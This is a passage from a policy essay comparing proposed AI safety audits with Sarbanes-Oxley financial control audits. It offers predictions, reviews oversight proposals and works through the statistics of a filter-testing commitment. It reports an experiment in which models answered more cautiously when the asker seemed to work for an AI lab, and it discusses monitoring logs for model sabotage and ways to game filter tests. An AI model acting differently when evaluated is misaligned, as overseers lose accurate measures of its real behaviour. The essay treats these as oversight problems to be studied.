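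The rarity of catastrophes weakens an auditor's incentive to look for problems. In the auditor incentive model, an auditor gains from reporting a weakness only if the expected loss from missing it exceeds the cost of telling the client, which was $200,000 in the earlier example. If a missed weakness surfaces once in 1,000 cases, the auditor must stand to lose more than $200 million when it does. A small assessment firm would go bankrupt before paying that much, so the size of a possible catastrophe only partly offsets its rarity. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, and if developers have to report them, they could reveal some of the weaknesses auditors missed, as restatements do in accounting.

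A model may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab. It gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Tests could therefore make models look safer than they are for ordinary users. But evaluators can repeat many tests thousands of times, while the pump company's auditor had only a few months of reviews to examine. That is a good reason to hope that AI audits could be more substantive than control audits.

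### Six predictions

These predictions cover the years to about 2030. The percentages are rough judgments.

#### Self-assessment alone will reveal few problems before they cause incidents

At most about a third of companies that restated their accounts had warned investors beforehand, even though many had a control audit. SB 53 doesn't require large developers to have an auditor or to say whether their safeguards are adequate, so they will probably give even less warning.

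About 40 percent of exempt companies report weak controls, but they are only an apparent counterexample. They have to reach a conclusion about their controls, and the weakness they most often admit is a shortage of trained accountants, which is not very embarrassing for a small company. An AI developer would have much more to lose by admitting that its models could break out of a test and hack other companies.

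This prediction is about 80 percent likely to be right. It would be wrong if developers had disclosed the specific weakness involved before at least half of serious incidents. A general statement that models may misbehave wouldn't count, since a developer can include one in every report.

#### Outside checks will help most early on, and where someone inspects the auditors

Auditors found most of the unrepaired control deficiencies in the first years of Section 404, and they issued more adverse opinions after PCAOB inspectors criticized their work. Brundage and colleagues report that U.S. and British government testers have found safety problems that AI developers fixed before release.

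The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will probably find many broken promises in the first year or two. Developers will then fix the easy ones, and auditors will learn which findings upset their clients. If nobody inspects the auditors, their reports will probably list fewer problems whether or not the safeguards improve.

Confidence in this prediction is lower, at about 65 percent, because most threshold studies found that attestation did not improve small companies' accounts, and AI audits may also add little from the start. The prediction would be wrong if the first Illinois audits found almost nothing, or if, several years later, uninspected auditors were still catching most of the flaws that government testers find.

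#### Punishing candor will reduce it

Companies that reported weaknesses before a restatement fared worse afterward than those that had not. SB 53 could create a similar incentive for AI developers to say little of substance, because a vague promise is hard to break. The law's penalties are small for these developers, but lawsuits and a falling share price could cost them far more.

Angela Zhang expects shareholders to demand more openness about safety once AI developers sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do in November 2026. The accounting evidence gives reason to doubt this, because Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed outside capital, and frontier developers need a lot of it.

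If a regulator or court penalizes a developer based on its own disclosures, there is about a 70 percent chance that other developers' next frameworks and reports will be vaguer. This prediction would be wrong if those documents included as many measurable thresholds and disclosed as many failed tests as before.

#### Effort will go to what is easy to document

After the 2007 reforms, companies tested slightly fewer controls but kept slightly more documentation. Some auditors accepted meeting notes as evidence that managers had reviewed the results properly.

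Governance is the easiest thing for AI developers to document because it already consists largely of committee rules, approvals and reporting lines. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as cheap and unlikely to delay releases, and model audits as expensive and disruptive, so a developer in a hurry will prefer governance audits. The accounting evidence on company-wide weaknesses and fraud suggests that governance does matter, but an auditor can't tell from a safety committee's minutes whether the committee was able to stop a release. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

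This prediction is about 85 percent likely to be right. It would be wrong if most new compliance work went into attacking safeguards, testing security and repeating earlier checks. Developers rarely publish such details, so the published results of the Illinois audits may be the best source.

#### Audits will rarely examine risks outside the law's definition

The clean control opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's parent didn't cover the risks that caused the bank to fail. AI laws also have gaps. Brundage and colleagues find that SB 53 and New York's law leave out harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm. The EU's Code covers these only in part. The White House accord specifically mentions cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

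A favorable audit could therefore mislead the public. Avani Desai, whose company sells AI assessments, warns that customers might mistake a narrow favorable report for an endorsement of the whole system (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Financial auditors have long had this problem, because many people believe a clean audit rules out fraud.

The Illinois law's definitions closely follow California's, so it is about 85 percent likely that its audits will contain little about the excluded harms. This prediction would be wrong if auditors routinely covered emotional dependence in as much detail as biological weapons. Developers may still study these harms, since lawsuits and angry customers also give them reasons to.

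#### Fixed costs will favor large developers, but only modestly

As a share of assets, small public companies spent about seven times as much on Section 404 compliance as large ones. The gap will probably be smaller among AI developers, because SB 53's revenue threshold exempts the smallest from most of its duties. The EU's threshold is based on computing power, so a start-up with little revenue could cross it. Even then, compliance would probably cost much less than training the model. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) makes the same argument about the cost of joining a proposed industry regulator.

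There is about a 60 percent chance that large developers will gain some advantage over smaller ones but compliance costs won't drive any frontier developer out of the market. The first part would be wrong if compliance costs rose in proportion to revenue. The second would be wrong if a developer sold itself or stopped training large models and could credibly blame these costs.

### Who should do the checking

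Most of the writers who draw on other industries agree that developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own safeguards, but disagree about who else should check those safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, overseen by a body like the PCAOB, to have access to confidential information, including a model's internals, governance records and staff interviews. They doubt that governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust a report. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody can yet audit at either of the top two levels.

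The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) also proposes independent audits and an oversight body, but it would additionally require individuals to personally certify a developer's claims. It adds two rules with no accounting equivalent. Developers would have to disclose the humanlike features of their products, and they could not escape responsibility by treating an AI system as a legal person. The accounting evidence on certification is mixed. Certification may have helped expose the HealthSouth fraud, but it didn't remove the advantage of not disclosing weaknesses.

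Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, would start with a team inside the company that reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. The team could identify ineffective risk practices, correct the board's understanding of the risks and hear from whistleblowers. Schuett accepts that it would slow work down, that senior managers could capture it and that its value would depend on its staff's ability. Gomez and her co-authors see advantages in combining a permanent head of internal audit with outside specialists. In late 2025 they found little evidence that existing assessments covered developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks.

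The accounting research somewhat supports starting with internal review, since its findings are more favorable to management's assessment than to the auditor's attestation. Internal auditors also uncovered WorldCom's fraud. But an internal team reports to the board, so outsiders might never learn what it found.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concludes that a regime needs capable leadership, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties, and that weakness in any of these leads to more security gaps. By this standard, SB 53 has penalties but weak verification, and each developer largely writes its own requirements.

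RAND's strictest option would add inspections and have government specialists try to break into developers' systems. Its industry-led option would probably have more lenient rules, though developers might follow them more sincerely after helping to write them. Edelman's research on employers who helped shape the standards courts applied to them is a reason for caution about this option.

Mark Thomas proposes a compromise modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Frontier developers would have to follow the new body's rules, but people outside the industry would hold most of its board seats. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund it, which would reduce any one developer's influence over its budget. Thomas points out that earlier proposals for such a body did not explain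 who would check compliance. He would give the new body its own examiners, and he expects developers to want them to be strict with competitors.

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl doubts that a market for private AI verifiers can work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade bundles of loans, and took their business elsewhere if an agency wouldn't give a high enough grade. Scholl expects similar pressure to lead licensed AI verifiers to meet the government's minimum standard and compete on speed and price. He also notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000. Assigning verifiers at random would prevent developers from choosing lenient ones, but it would remove the competition that supporters hope will improve testing.

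Scholl is criticizing a voluntary scheme that protects certified developers from some lawsuits, so his argument applies less directly to compulsory audits. But developers would also hire their own auditors under the FRONTIER Act, so they would have a similar reason to look for lenient ones. Brundage and his co-authors share this concern and want to explore other ways of paying auditors. The PCAOB's experience suggests that inspections can offset some of the pressure from clients, though the KPMG leak shows that an audit firm can corrupt them.

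### One commitment, written two ways

Suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its developer relies on filters to block dangerous requests. The table gives two invented versions of the commitment the developer's framework might contain.

| | Written for the file | Written for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Before each release, the safety team will evaluate the filters, document the results and present them to the safety committee | The developer will not release the model until outside testers have made 50 attempts to get prohibited help and succeeded at most once |
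| Evidence of compliance | A test report and the minutes of a meeting | The number of successful attempts |
| If 20 attempts succeed | The developer may release the model | The developer must improve the filters and pass a new test |
| After release | No further test until the next model | A new test every 90 days, with restricted access if the model fails |
| Easiest way to cheat | Run an easy test | Pick lenient testers, or tune the filters to the test questions |

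A developer could fully keep the first promise even if its filters failed 40 percent of the time. Cunningham similarly points out that a company can have strong controls and still misstate its accounts.

The second promise is much better, but 50 attempts are too few to prove that the filters are safe. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, filters that fail 10 percent of the time would have a 3 percent chance of passing the test. That chance rises to 28 percent for filters that fail 5 percent of the time, and to 91 percent for those that fail 1 percent of the time. Someone who made 100 attempts against filters with a 1 percent failure rate would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Software could make that many, but only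 with attack methods that someone had thought to include.

The rules for choosing testers also matter. A government laboratory could select them and keep the questions secret, so that the developer couldn't tune its filters to the test. The testers could use ordinary customer accounts, which would make the model less likely to detect an evaluator and respond more cautiously.

A developer free to choose its own wording will probably prefer the first version, so a regulator may have to set a minimum, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the amount of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53.

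For some risks, such as sabotage by the model, researchers have no agreed test that could supply a number like one success in 50. A framework could instead require staff to log every warning from the monitoring system as it occurs, along with who investigated it and what they changed. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, lists records made at the time among the things missing from the FRONTIER Act. An auditor could pick warnings at random and repeat the investigations, as the PCAOB told auditors to do with managers' reviews. Staff could still fill in the log without investigating anything, but an auditor could catch them by planting a few false warnings.
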